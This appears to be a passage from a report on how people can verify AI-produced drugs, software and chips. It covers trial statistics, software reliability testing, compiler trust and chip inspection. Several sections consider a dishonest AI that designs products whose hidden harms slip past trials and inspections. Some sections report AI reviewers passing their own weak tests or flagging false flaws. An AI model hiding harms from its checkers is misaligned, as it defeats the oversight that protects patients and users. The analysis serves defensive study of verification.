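In the dispute between Christiano and Wentworth, one of the main replies to the pessimists was that reviewers can ask for explanations or a simpler version, and refuse whatever they still cannot follow. This also answers part of the argument about approval, because refusing unclear work removes the reward for producing it.

However, the AI also produces its explanations, and the same training may have made them more persuasive without making them more accurate. Bowkis and colleagues consider several ways to help reviewers, such as choosing and training them carefully, making the AI point out its important decisions, and having experts argue against each other. They expect these to improve reviewers' judgement, but probably not by enough, and they think more elaborate methods will be necessary, though they do not test this.

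The reply also assumes that reviewers will ask and refuse, but often they do not. According to research cited in *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), developers trust AI-written code too much, skip critical review, and rate it as more secure than human-written code, despite evidence to the contrary. The paper also cites tests in which 45% of AI-written code samples failed on security and newer and larger models did no better.

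Scientific reviewers may also leave code unread. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Several were impressed that AI reviewers had examined the code behind a paper, and one remarked that a human reviewer would not have opened it. When judging an AI reviewer's criticism of code, one scientist asked another AI whether it was correct instead of reading the code, and another thought the criticism seemed right but had not gone through all the code. These individual comments do not show how common the habit is.

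Sometimes experts do object, and people use the product anyway. In 2006 the US standards agency NIST approved Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating the random numbers that encryption relies on. The design contained numbers that nobody had properly explained, and in 2007 two researchers at Microsoft pointed out that whoever chose them could have kept a way to predict the method's output. Companies were free to use alternatives, but the security company RSA kept the method as the default in one of its products until 2013, when leaked documents strengthened suspicions that the US National Security Agency had planted a backdoor. NIST withdrew the method in 2014.

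Braz and Aeberhard found that simply asking reviewers to look for security problems made a large difference, so some neglect is easy to correct. An organisation could also make refusal the default, so that an unsure reviewer does not have to justify holding up the work.

That rule would settle few comparisons if reviewers were rarely sure. In the experiment by Baig and colleagues, researchers were strongly confident after discussion in only 65 of 353 comparisons between proposals for the same question. Accepting only those judgements would have left more than four-fifths of the comparisons undecided, and the other pair of researchers still disagreed with almost a third of the accepted judgements.

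## What trials can show about an AI-designed drug

Regulators ask for results from cells, animals and people before approving a drug, because even expert chemists often can't tell from a molecule's structure whether it will damage the liver. Medicine therefore has long experience of checking things that nobody fully understands, and some of its failures are well documented.

### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

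Developers first test whether a molecule affects its target by measuring how strongly it binds to the target protein, then repeat the test in living cells. They also check for some well-known dangers, such as damage to DNA. These tests cover only the proteins and cells chosen for them. For example, when rentosertib's developers tested it on 430 kinases, they learned nothing directly about other kinds of protein or about the substances the liver turns the drug into.

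AI has made rapid progress at this stage. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described small proteins that one of its general-purpose models designed to bind five targets. Specialised biology models supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which candidates to make. The company Onava tested 322 of them, and 35 (about 11%) bound their targets. One target accounted for 18 of the 35, and another for only one. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported 19%, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), though the two experiments used partly different targets. OpenAI's models did much better when they started from antibodies that already worked. Of 182 new sequences for the binding loops of six small antibodies, 128 (about 70%) bound.

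A laboratory can test binding quickly and discard the failures, so a failure rate of 89% is not a serious problem here. Showing that a protein binds nothing else is much harder. A Japanese report, oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), says that tests of specificity, stability, biological activity and safety are still to come. Screening DNA orders for known hazards would not replace those tests.

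Animal studies come next, usually in two species, one of them not a rodent. Researchers give some animals much higher doses than people will receive, then examine their organs. These studies can miss symptoms such as headache or low mood, which animals can't report. In 2000, Harry Olson and colleagues looked at 150 compounds that were toxic in people and found that animal studies had given warning of 71% of the toxic effects. The study left out compounds that had not harmed people, so it could not measure how often animal tests raise false alarms.

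Phase 1 is the first trial in people, usually with 20 to 100 healthy volunteers. Doctors start with a low dose and raise it, measuring how long the drug stays in the blood and watching for side effects. In 2006, six volunteers in London received TGN1412, an antibody intended for arthritis and leukaemia, at one five-hundredth of a dose that monkeys had tolerated. All six suffered multiple organ failure within a day but survived. Phase 1 is good at revealing common harms that appear quickly. It rarely shows whether a drug works, and the volunteers are usually younger and healthier than the patients the drug is meant for.

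In phase 2, doctors give the drug to dozens or hundreds of patients to choose a dose and look for signs of benefit. Rentosertib's phase 2 trial was small, with 71 patients and 12 weeks of treatment. It could detect a fairly large change in breathing, but not an effect on survival or a harm that takes a year to develop.

Phase 3 is meant to establish whether the drug works. Researchers assign patients at random to the drug or a comparison treatment, and usually neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting which. The groups should then differ only by chance and by treatment. Insilico Medicine calls rentosertib's phase 3 trial the first for a drug driven by generative AI. The trial will enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China and compare the drug with a placebo for 52 weeks, according to the Chinese financial news item *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (金融界, 2026).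 The main measure is how fast patients' forced vital capacity declines, and researchers will also record how long the disease takes to progress.

Developers choose the size of a phase 3 trial mainly to detect the benefit, so it may be too small to reveal rare harms. After approval, regulators rely on studies of medical records and on reports from doctors, patients and manufacturers. Far more people take the drug at this stage, but nobody examines them as closely. In 2006, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of side-effect reporting and found that typically about 94% of side effects went unreported.

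### Fialuridine

Fialuridine was a promising treatment for hepatitis B, a viral infection of the liver. Studies in mice, rats, dogs and monkeys had not shown that it would poison the human liver. People had taken it for up to four weeks in earlier trials, and the amount of virus in their blood had fallen.

In 1993, the US National Institutes of Health began a trial in which 15 patients were to take the drug for 24 weeks. In the thirteenth week, one of them suddenly developed liver failure. Doctors stopped the treatment for everyone, but the damage continued. Seven patients became severely ill. Five of them died, and two survived after liver transplants. Doctors had attributed some deaths after the earlier trials to other causes, but reviewers later suspected that the drug had contributed to them.

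Researchers eventually found a likely explanation. Fialuridine damages mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy. Human mitochondria have a protein that carries the drug inside, while the mouse version does not reach the mitochondria. In 2014, a team reported that fialuridine caused liver failure in mice whose livers consisted largely of human cells. That test would have been very useful in 1993, but the researchers developed it already knowing which harm to look for.

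The harm was common, severely affecting almost half the patients in the final trial, and it was not hard to recognise once advanced. The animal tests missed it because the animals differed from people, and the short human trials largely missed it because it took time to develop. Enrolling more people in four-week trials would have helped little unless researchers had also followed them for longer.

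### The rule of three

When none of the patients in a trial has a particular harm, a simple calculation gives an upper limit on how common the harm could be. Suppose each patient has the same chance $p$ of the harm, regardless of what happens to the others. The chance that one patient escapes it is $1-p$, so the chance that all $n$ escape is $(1-p)^n$. For the usual 95% limit, we find the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

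$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

$$n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The rule of three gives a 95% upper limit on the rate of a harm when a trial records no cases of it. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has the harm, the limit is 3/3,000, or one in 1,000. If the true rate were higher, fewer than 5% of such trials would record no cases. This is not the same as a 95% chance that the true rate is lower.

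A rate of one in 1,000 may still affect many people if the drug is widely used. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, researchers would need to see no cases in 30,000 patients, which is more than most developers can afford to enrol.

For any harm that none of the 54 patients on rentosertib had in phase 2, the limit is about 5%. If all 320 patients in the phase 3 trial took the drug and none had the harm, the limit would be about 0.9%, but some will take a placebo, so it will be higher. A larger trial in the same disease was possible, as *ALOFT-IPF* (Johnson, 2026) reports on one of another drug, admilparant, with about 1,255 adults. Two-thirds of the adults were assigned to one of two doses, so if none of those patients had a given harm, the limit would be about 0.4%.

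Regulators accept limits like these. ICH E1, an international guideline from 1994, covers drugs for long-term use against non-life-threatening conditions. It suggests testing about 1,500 people in total, with at least 100 of them taking the drug for a year. If none of those 100 people has a particular serious harm, the upper limit on its one-year rate is 3%.

The 5% chance of missing a harm applies to each harm separately. If a drug caused 20 unrelated harms, each in one patient in 1,000, a trial of 3,000 patients would on average miss one of them. But it would probably find many of the others, which would give the developers good reason to investigate further.

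### What a clean record leaves open

The rule assumes that the trial would record every case. Let $s$ be the chance that it records the harm in a patient who is going to suffer it. The chance of a recorded case is then $ps$ for each patient, and the same calculation gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{ns}.$$

If the trial records only a tenth of cases, a clean record in 3,000 patients gives a limit of one in 100. If it can't record any, $s$ is zero and there is no limit, because the record would be clean even if the drug eventually harmed everyone who took it.

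A trial can miss a harm that appears only after follow-up ends. From the 1940s, doctors prescribed diethylstilbestrol to pregnant women because they believed it prevented miscarriage. In 1971, doctors in Boston linked it to a rare vaginal cancer in those women's daughters, who had developed it in their teens or early twenties. A trial that followed the mothers until they gave birth would have missed these cancers, however many women took part.

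The limit also applies only to people like those in the trial. A trial without pregnant women gives no limit on harm to fetuses, and they suffered the worst of thalidomide's damage. Researchers sometimes have good reason to expect two groups to respond alike, but they need evidence for that from outside the trial. Rentosertib's phase 3 trial has all its centres in China, so it will leave some uncertainty about patients elsewhere, who may differ in their genes, diets and other medicines.

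Sometimes a drug harms patients during a trial but nobody measures the harm. US regulators approved fenfluramine, an appetite suppressant, in 1973. In 1997, doctors at the Mayo Clinic and their colleagues reported damaged heart valves in 24 women who had taken it with another diet drug, and the manufacturer withdrew fenfluramine that year. An ordinary ultrasound scan could find the damage once doctors knew what to look for. But valve damage may cause no symptoms for a long time, and the drug's developers had not routinely scanned people's hearts.

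Enrolling more patients would not have solved any of these problems. Longer follow-up, a wider range of patients and more medical tests would all help, but each adds to the cost, and researchers still have to decide when to stop.

### Rofecoxib

The rule of three works for harms that hardly ever occur without the drug. Heart attacks are common, so some patients will have them even if the drug causes none, and researchers need to compare patients who take the drug with patients who don't.

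Merck designed rofecoxib, which it sold as Vioxx, to relieve pain with less damage to the stomach than older drugs. US regulators approved it in 1999. In a trial of 8,076 people with arthritis, published in 2000, rofecoxib caused about half as many serious stomach and gut problems as naproxen, an older painkiller. But 0.4% of patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% on naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen might protect the heart. The trial could not rule this out because it had no placebo group.

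A later trial did. Merck gave rofecoxib or a placebo to 2,586 people for up to three years to test whether the drug prevented growths in the bowel. Heart attacks, strokes and similar events affected 46 patients on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo, or about 1.5% and 0.8% a year. That is roughly one additional case for every 140 people who took the drug for a year. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after more than 80 million people had taken it.

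An increase of that size is easy to miss. In a one-year trial with 1,000 patients in each group, we would expect about 15 cases on the drug and eight on placebo, and a difference of seven could easily arise by chance. Individual doctors had even less evidence, since a heart attack in a 65-year-old gives little reason to suspect a painkiller. Doctors noticed the pattern with thalidomide because the birth defects it caused were so unusual.

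In 2005, a study led by David Graham of the US Food and Drug Administration estimated that rofecoxib had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The estimate is uncertain because it depends on how much of the drug people took and for how long. Even so, a drug's harm can affect tens of thousands of people and remain in dispute for years, despite large trials and monitoring by a regulator.

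### More candidates than trials

AI can shorten the search for a molecule, but it doesn't shorten a 52-week trial. Insilico had a candidate drug 18 months after choosing rentosertib's target in the body. The first phase 3 patient received the drug more than two years after the paper describing that work appeared, and the trial will take at least another year.

If AI finds candidate drugs faster than researchers can test them, a backlog will build up. Untested drugs harm nobody, though patients may die waiting for one that works. The danger is that developers and regulators respond to the backlog by making trials shorter or smaller. If 30,000 volunteers were split evenly among 10 drugs, 3,000 could take each one, ignoring placebo groups. With 100 drugs, only 300 could take each, and the upper limit on the rate of a harm that didn't appear in the trial would rise from one in 1,000 to one in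 100.

AI could also reduce the need for trials by choosing better candidates. In 2024, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted drugs discovered with AI that had completed trials by the end of 2023. Of the 24 that had finished phase 1, 21 succeeded, which is better than usual for the industry. Of the ten that had finished phase 2, four succeeded, which is about normal. The samples are small and AI has improved a great deal since then, but the results suggest that AI was already good at designing molecules people could tolerate, and that choosing a target that would help patients was harder.

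### A cancer treatment nobody understands

In *Math 2.0* (Tao, 2026), a public lecture at Caltech in October 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao discussed the role of human understanding in applying mathematics to the real world. In one thought experiment, he imagined a cancer treatment produced by AI that comes with a formal certificate of correctness and has passed a phase 3 trial, but no human understands how the AI found it. He asked how comfortable people would be taking it.

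Critics replied that a patient with stage 4 cancer would welcome the treatment. They are probably right about that patient. If a disease is likely to kill someone within a year, a drug that improves their chances is worth taking even if it might carry a one-in-100 risk of a fatal side effect. Such a patient also has little reason to worry about harms that take 20 years to develop. The same evidence would be much too weak to justify giving a vaccine or a vitamin pill to millions of healthy people.

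In *Verification Is Not Knowledge* (Hullman, 2026), the computer scientist Jessica Hullman argues that the critics have misunderstood what is at stake. She thinks people who defend understanding lose the argument once they accept that it is just a feeling of insight in a scientist's head, because such a feeling will always look optional next to a cure. She thinks the important question is what happens when something goes wrong. The AI in Tao's example might have passed the trial by exploiting a weakness in it, and people would then need someone who could explain what the result rested on and respond to challenges.

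Her reply is persuasive about what should happen after approval, but it doesn't give the patient a good reason to refuse, because the patient could take the drug while researchers study how it works. The formal certificate would not settle the matter either, because it could cover only a mathematical description of the treatment and the body.

Knowing how someone found a drug is also different from knowing how it works. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin after mould contaminated one of his dishes, and the accident did not make the drug more dangerous. If doctors understood what the AI's treatment did in the body, patients would have little reason to care how the AI had found it.

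Doctors often use drugs without that understanding too. They used aspirin for more than 70 years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it reduces pain and inflammation. US regulators approved lithium for mania in 1970 and metformin for diabetes in 1994, and researchers still disagree about how each of them works. If regulators had required a full explanation, they would have kept useful treatments from millions of people. So banning every AI-designed drug that people can't explain would hold those drugs to a stricter standard than we apply to other drugs.

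These cases are less reassuring than they look, because we remember the drugs that turned out well. Aspirin and lithium have also been used for decades, unlike a new drug. Understanding how a drug works can also help researchers decide which harms to look for. In 1999, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania reported that drugs like rofecoxib reduced a substance that helps prevent blood clots without reducing another that promotes them. This suggested a danger to the heart five years before Merck withdrew rofecoxib. But such knowledge helps only if people act on it, and the warning did not lead to a large trial designed to test for that danger before the withdrawal.

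Nobody knew how lithium worked, including the people who developed it as a drug. An advanced AI might understand its drug far better than the people checking it. That would help if the AI were honest, because it could tell them which side effects to watch for. If it were dishonest, it might have designed the drug to have effects that their tests would miss.

### If the designer can anticipate the trial

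A drug can pass a trial because of a weakness in the trial, even if nobody meant to exploit it. In the 1980s, doctors gave encainide and flecainide to people who had survived heart attacks. The drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, and patients with those heartbeats were more likely to die, so doctors expected the drugs to save lives. When researchers ran a trial that counted deaths, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

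The doctors had relied on a stand-in for what they cared about. An AI that searches millions of molecules for the best score on a stand-in could make this problem worse by finding molecules that raise the score without helping patients. Forced vital capacity is a better measure than irregular heartbeats were, since patients whose capacity falls quickly tend to die sooner. But it is still a stand-in, and a trial of 320 patients may be too small to show whether rentosertib helps people live longer.

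A designer that deliberately took the trial into account would be a more serious problem. The rule of three relies on the assumptions that a harm strikes patients at random and that the trial is a fair sample of later use. These are reasonable approximations for many accidental harms, and past cases help researchers judge where they fail. But the rule gives no protection against a designer that exploits differences between the trial and later use to hide a harm. A trial that found no harm would still limit how common the harms it could detect might be, but it would give much less reason to think that other harms were rare.

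If researchers assign patients at random and those on the drug live longer than those on placebo, the drug has helped them during the trial, whatever its designer intended. A phase 3 trial can therefore give strong evidence that an untrusted AI's drug works, provided the trial's main measure is something patients care about, but it gives much weaker evidence that the drug does nothing else.

There is no evidence that any existing AI can plan around a trial in this way. It would need to predict a molecule's effects on people more accurately than drug developers can, and roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials still fail. A program like the one behind rentosertib is far from able to do this. But people could develop the ability while pursuing a goal they very much want, because an AI that could predict side effects accurately would also save many lives.

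People could make such planning harder by having independent scientists choose the tests after the design is final. They could also ask other researchers to work out how the drug acts, and follow patients for much longer than usual. A drug can't change how it acts when the trial ends, so tests the designer did not foresee could still expose a hidden harm.

Regulators could also release the drug gradually, for example by limiting it to 10,000 patients for the first five years and comparing them with similar patients who don't take it. This would limit how many people an unnoticed harm could affect. But half of untreated patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis die within two to three years, so if the drug worked, many people would die waiting for it.

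## Testing and inspecting software, chips and machines

Engineers can test a program far more thoroughly than doctors can test a drug, because they can copy it perfectly and run it millions of times without hurting anyone. Even so, they often can't show that a complicated program or chip does nothing harmful.

### How long a test would take

Some aircraft software must fail less than once in a billion hours of use. By the rule of three, testers would need about three billion hours without a failure to support a claim that the software meets this requirement. A single unit running day and night would take about 342,000 years.

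At NASA, Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long testers would have to wait to see a failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single unit would run for an average of 1.14 million years before it failed. With 10,000 units running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years. One failure gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate, and in an example where testers waited for three, the test took 342 years with 10,000 units.

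Programmers usually repair each fault they find, so a program improves during testing. Butler and Finelli examined whether this would shorten the wait, using data from an earlier experiment. After six repairs, one program failed on fewer than one input in 1,000. If the trend continued, it would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years to appear. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, so each remaining fault takes longer to find.

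Testing takes much less time for a system that people rarely use but can test quickly. If a program has to respond only once a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's figure falls to 1.3 years. But a flight-control computer handles about ten inputs a second, so testers can't save time this way. They must also check whether each answer is right, which may take longer than running the program. When an AI has solved a problem that people could not, testers may have no correct answer to compare with.

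Later work supports a modest role for this kind of measurement. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that only "relatively modest" levels of reliability can be justified scientifically. For example, a year of running without a failure supports a claim of no more than about one failure in 2,900 hours, which would be acceptable for a word processor but not for an aircraft.

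### Copies that fail together

Testing many units at once works well for random failures. For instance, cosmic rays can flip bits in computer memory, at different times in different computers. Testing a thousand computers for a year therefore reveals about as much about this risk as testing one for a thousand years.

A design fault is different because every copy has it and will fail under the same conditions. In 2015, the US Federal Aviation Administration warned airlines that the generator control units on the Boeing 787 would shut down after 248 days of continuous power because a counter in their software would overflow. If testers had run 10,000 of these units for 240 days each, they would have recorded 57.6 million hours without seeing the problem. Running one unit for nine more days would have revealed it, and a laboratory test eventually found it.

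Spare units give little protection against such faults. The 787 had four main control units, but if someone had switched them all on together, they would all have shut down together.

One possible remedy is to ask separate teams to write the same program and let the versions vote. Suppose each of three versions gives a wrong answer on one run in a million. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong on the same run is about

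$$3 \times (10^{-6})^2 = 3 \times 10^{-12}.$$

If all three versions make the same mistakes, the chance of failure is still one in a million, so the extra versions add no protection. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

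Showing that errors are independent is also very hard in highly reliable programs. Butler and Finelli give an example in which each version fails about once in 100,000 hours and two fail together about once in ten million hours. Testers could run the system for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. They might then conclude that the errors were independent and expect a joint failure only once in several billion hours, which would make the system look hundreds of times safer than it was.

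Testing more copies of a system helps testers find hidden functions that can cause harmful behaviour at any time, but not those triggered only by a condition that none of the copies meets.

### Routes through a program

Testers cannot feasibly create every possible condition for most large programs. A program makes many decisions as it runs, such as whether a file exists or a number is negative, and each decision can send it along a different path. A program with $n$ independent yes-or-no decisions has $2^n$ paths. Sixty decisions give about $1.15 \times 10^{18}$ paths, which would take more than 36 years to test at a billion paths a second. Programmers call this exponential growth path explosion. Most large programs contain thousands of decisions and repeat many of them.

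Testers often measure *coverage*, the share of a program's lines that their tests have run. High coverage can be misleading. In a program with 60 decisions, one test might take the "yes" side of each and another the "no" side. Together they could run every line but follow only two of the possible paths.

According to *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, the code paths that attackers exploit may run only when a program handles an error or when two events happen at almost the same moment. Defenders have limited time and computing power and must not disrupt systems in use, while an attacker can concentrate on one target for as long as they like. The paper therefore warns that when an automated search finds no flaw, it has often just failed to reach the code where one could be.

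Testing is still useful, because many paths through a program differ in ways that don't matter, so one test can represent a large group of them. Some tools also steer new tests towards parts of the program that earlier tests missed. These methods find many accidental faults, but they give much weaker evidence about hidden functions, since testers may not know which differences between paths matter.

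The paper recommends preventing some flaws while the AI is writing the code. For example, a strict rule could require a check that each read from a list stays within the list's memory. The rule would apply on every path through the program, including those nobody tests, but people can write such rules only for flaws they already know about.

### Testing in ordinary use

A machine can also pass a test by behaving differently during it. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests in a laboratory, but researchers at West Virginia University measured two of them on ordinary roads and reported in 2014 that the cars emitted about 5 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The next year, Volkswagen admitted to using software that reduced emissions during official tests, and said about 11 million cars had the type of engine concerned.

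The software was a hidden payload that went undetected through years of official testing. The researchers measured a known kind of harm in conditions that the official test did not cover, so they didn't need to read the software or even suspect that it existed. The same approach could work for an AI-designed machine, provided people know what to measure and the harm appears while they are measuring. Measuring exhaust gases would not have revealed a hidden function that affected the brakes.

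### Reading the source code

Inspection can easily reveal some faults that testers would rarely encounter. In 1994, the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions slightly wrong. Intel estimated that this would happen about once in nine billion random divisions. The cause was five missing entries in a table of 1,066 on the chip. Someone comparing the table with the correct version could have found them in minutes. Intel could not patch chips it had already sold, so it offered to replace them, at a cost of about $475 million.

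Inspecting software usually means reading its *source code*, the text that programmers write, which a program called a compiler translates into instructions for the computer. Ken Thompson's Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), showed that reading source code is not enough if the compiler is untrustworthy, since the program that runs may do something that isn't in its source code. Reading the compiler's own source code isn't enough either, because another compiler translated it.

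Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015) quotes the moral of Thompson's lecture, which is that people can't fully trust code they did not create themselves. He suggested that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote the software. The advice is sensible, but it would not have protected the users of XZ Utils, who trusted a contributor with a good record, and it is even harder to apply when the producer is an AI.

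*David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* describes a way to check that a compiler program matches its source code, which Wheeler developed in a 2005 paper and his 2009 doctoral dissertation. If the makers of compiler A produced the program by having A translate its own source code, people need the program, its source code and an independently made compiler, T, to do the check.

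1. They use T to translate A's source code. The result, X, will contain different instructions from A, because T translates in its own way, but it should do the same job.
2. They use X to translate A's source code again, which produces another program, Y.
3. They compare Y with A, bit by bit.

If A matches its source code, then A and X translate programs by the same rules and should produce identical results from the same text, so Y should be identical to A. If Y and A differ, something is wrong, though the cause may be innocent, such as a date stamp. Wheeler proved that, under certain assumptions, a match shows that the program corresponds to its source code. He demonstrated the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and one he had deliberately corrupted.

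The check assumes that nothing in T interferes with the comparison, though T can be malicious in other ways. To defeat the check, an attacker would have to corrupt both A and T, but the person doing the check can choose T after the attack or write a simple compiler for the purpose. The check also assumes that A always produces the same program from the same text, and that the computer used for the check has not been corrupted, since a corrupted machine could give a false result.

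A match shows only that people can learn what the compiler does by reading its source code. They still have to read and understand that code. Wheeler gives the example of a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio that quietly added data-reporting instructions to the programs it compiled. This check would not normally detect such an addition. If an AI writes a program that nobody can follow, Wheeler's method can help rule out a corrupted compiler, but it does not make the program easier to understand.

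### Comparing chips with their designs

Wheeler thinks a similar comparison could work for hardware, but it is much harder to show that two chips are identical than that two files are. There are also legal obstacles, because companies that license out parts of a chip's design often forbid the buyer to see what is inside those parts.

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Kison and colleagues tested how well people can check a finished chip against the design they sent to the factory. They used four chips, from older ones with larger features to a newer one from the 28-nanometre generation. One team could not alter the finished chips, so it made ten small changes to each chip's design files, which creates the same kind of mismatch as altering the chip would. Each change added or replaced a *cell*, a small group of transistors that carries out a simple operation.

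A second team had to find the changes without knowing where they were. It removed silicon from the back of each chip, took thousands of pictures with an electron microscope, and used software to compare every cell with the design. The slides by Puschner and colleagues give these results:

| Chip generation | Cells | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
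| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

The software flagged 554 cells out of 3.4 million, and 37 of those were real changes. This is a good result because a person can recheck 554 cells but not 3.4 million. The three changes it missed were all replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023), the researchers expect a cleaner room, a better microscope and improved software would help.

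The most advanced chips today have much smaller features than any of these. The team also made its changes at random positions, whereas a real attacker would choose more carefully. Preparing a chip for the microscope destroys it, so buyers can inspect only a sample and must assume the others are the same. Wheeler mentions an X-ray method that may eventually let people examine a whole chip without damaging it.

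A more basic limitation is that the comparison requires a trusted design. Puschner and colleagues assume that the design is harmless and that any tampering happens at the factory or in transit. This is reasonable for a company that designs its own chips and pays another company to make them. But if an AI designed the chip and included a hidden function, that function would be in the design file too. The chip would then match the design perfectly, but this would show only that the factory had followed the design.

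### Circuits that people find hard to interpret

AI already produces circuit designs that experts struggle to understand. Radio chips contain metal patterns that guide and combine signals, and engineers usually build them up from familiar shapes. Karahan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design*, used AI to work backwards from the desired performance to a pattern that would provide it. A grid of just 64 by 64 squares, each either metal or bare, allows $2^{4096}$ patterns, a number with more than 1,200 digits.

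Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025) reports that the AI's chip designs often defy intuition but outperform traditional chips. SciTechDaily quotes Kaushik Sengupta, who leads the research, as saying "humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better". The AI also produces faulty arrangements that human designers have to correct, so people can recognise at least some bad designs even if they cannot explain why the good ones work.

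The metal patterns are easier to check than they look. A pattern without transistors stores no data, and at normal power levels its response to two signals together is the sum of its responses to each. Once engineers measure its response to each frequency in a range, they can predict its response to any mixture of those frequencies, even an untested one. They can also calculate the response from the laws of electromagnetism without knowing why the AI chose that shape. The measurements don't cover frequencies outside the range, but those are easy to list and test.

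This advantage shrinks when engineers add transistors, because a transistor's response to combined signals can differ from the sum of its responses to each signal. It mostly disappears for a processor with memory, whose response to an input can depend on a long series of earlier inputs. Engineers therefore can't reliably judge how hard a design is to check by how hard it is to understand. A strange metal pattern may be fairly safe to accept, while a processor made of familiar parts may have far too many states to test.

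AI also helps to lay out ordinary digital chips. Tom's Hardware reports that companies have sent more than 100 designs to production after using an AI tool from Synopsys, which makes chip-design software. Tools like this mainly search for a better way to build a circuit whose function people have already described. Engineers can check the result against that description, but they lose this reference if they also let the AI decide how the circuit should behave.

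### AI-written tests and reviews

Without a trusted original to compare a chip with, engineers have to test it against a list of things it must and must not do. AI can help write these tests, but someone then has to check that the tests work. A useful test needs inputs that trigger a fault and a check that recognises the wrong result. A test can run the faulty part of a circuit and still pass the chip if it doesn't check the affected output.

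Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, but Validate the Instrument*, prepared 31 small circuit designs and made four faulty versions of each. They confirmed that permitted inputs could trigger all 124 faults and that the effects would show in the circuits' outputs. They asked three AI models for a total of 1,860 test plans. The AI provider's system accepted 1,857 of the responses, but only nine were valid for the real test system.

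The test system enforced a rule about resetting the circuit that nobody had given to the models, and the sample plan from the researchers' own trial run broke it too. Xiao and colleagues therefore drew no conclusion about the models' skill at writing tests. But the incident does show that the right format is weak evidence that a test plan is usable. If the researchers had stopped at the provider's check, they would have reported a 99.8% success rate for plans that were almost all unusable.

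A simple program that generated tests without AI caught 36 of the 124 faults with tests of 32 steps, 75 with 64 steps and only 78 with 128 steps, although the other 46 were all detectable. More testing of the same kind was therefore unlikely to find many of the remaining faults. Testers would probably need inputs or checks designed for particular faults, which are difficult to design without knowing what the faults might be.

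AI can also review a circuit's code directly. In *LLM-Assisted Detection and Repair of Hardware Security Vulnerabilities in Verilog Designs*, Santana, Gyaase and Zheng (2026) gave Microsoft Copilot 32 small designs, 27 with a known type of security flaw and five without. Copilot looked for flaws, wrote tests for them, and repaired designs that failed. By the end, 27 of the 32 designs (84%) had passed.

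That figure is less impressive than it sounds because Copilot wrote the tests that the designs had to pass. Santana and colleagues found that these tests were the weakest part of its work. Some did not establish whether the flaw was present, and others did not reset the circuit between tests, so one test could affect the next. Copilot was better at understanding the designs than at writing tests, and it often recognised the flaw before reaching the detailed security review.

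Copilot also reported at least one flaw in each of the five clean designs. Five is a small sample, but if the true rate of false alarms were below 55%, the chance of five false alarms in a row would be less than 5%. Copilot often treated a missing security feature as a flaw even when the circuit did not need it. Two of the clean designs then failed its tests, and the researchers chose not to let it repair them because the changes would probably have broken working circuits.

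False alarms like these make it hard to use such a reviewer to decide which designs to accept, because engineers would have to investigate each warning themselves or start ignoring them. Newer models may do better, and Copilot had no description of what each circuit was for. Santana and colleagues suggest supplying one, which should help a reviewer tell whether a circuit needs a protection it lacks.

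## Proofs that a machine can check, and what they leave out

Someone who has only a finished circuit or program must search it for faults. Checking takes much less work if the producer also supplies a *certificate*, extra evidence that a simple program can use to confirm that the solution meets a requirement. The strongest certificates are complete mathematical proofs, which can cover every possible input.

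Rice's theorem rules out a program that can judge every piece of software correctly. Checking a certificate is easier, because the checking program only has to follow the argument it receives and can reject the solution if any step fails. If the checking program works, even a hostile AI can't make it accept a false claim, although a true claim may not be the one people needed.

### Confirming that no solution exists

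For problems in NP, every yes-answer has short evidence, but a no-answer may not. Producers can often still supply evidence for a no-answer if people accept that it may be long. Tobias Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives a very small example. Suppose $x$ and $y$ can each be true or false, and someone wants to satisfy four conditions:

1. $x$ is true or $y$ is true.
2. $x$ is true or $y$ is false.
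3. $x$ is false or $y$ is true.
4. $x$ is false or $y$ is false.

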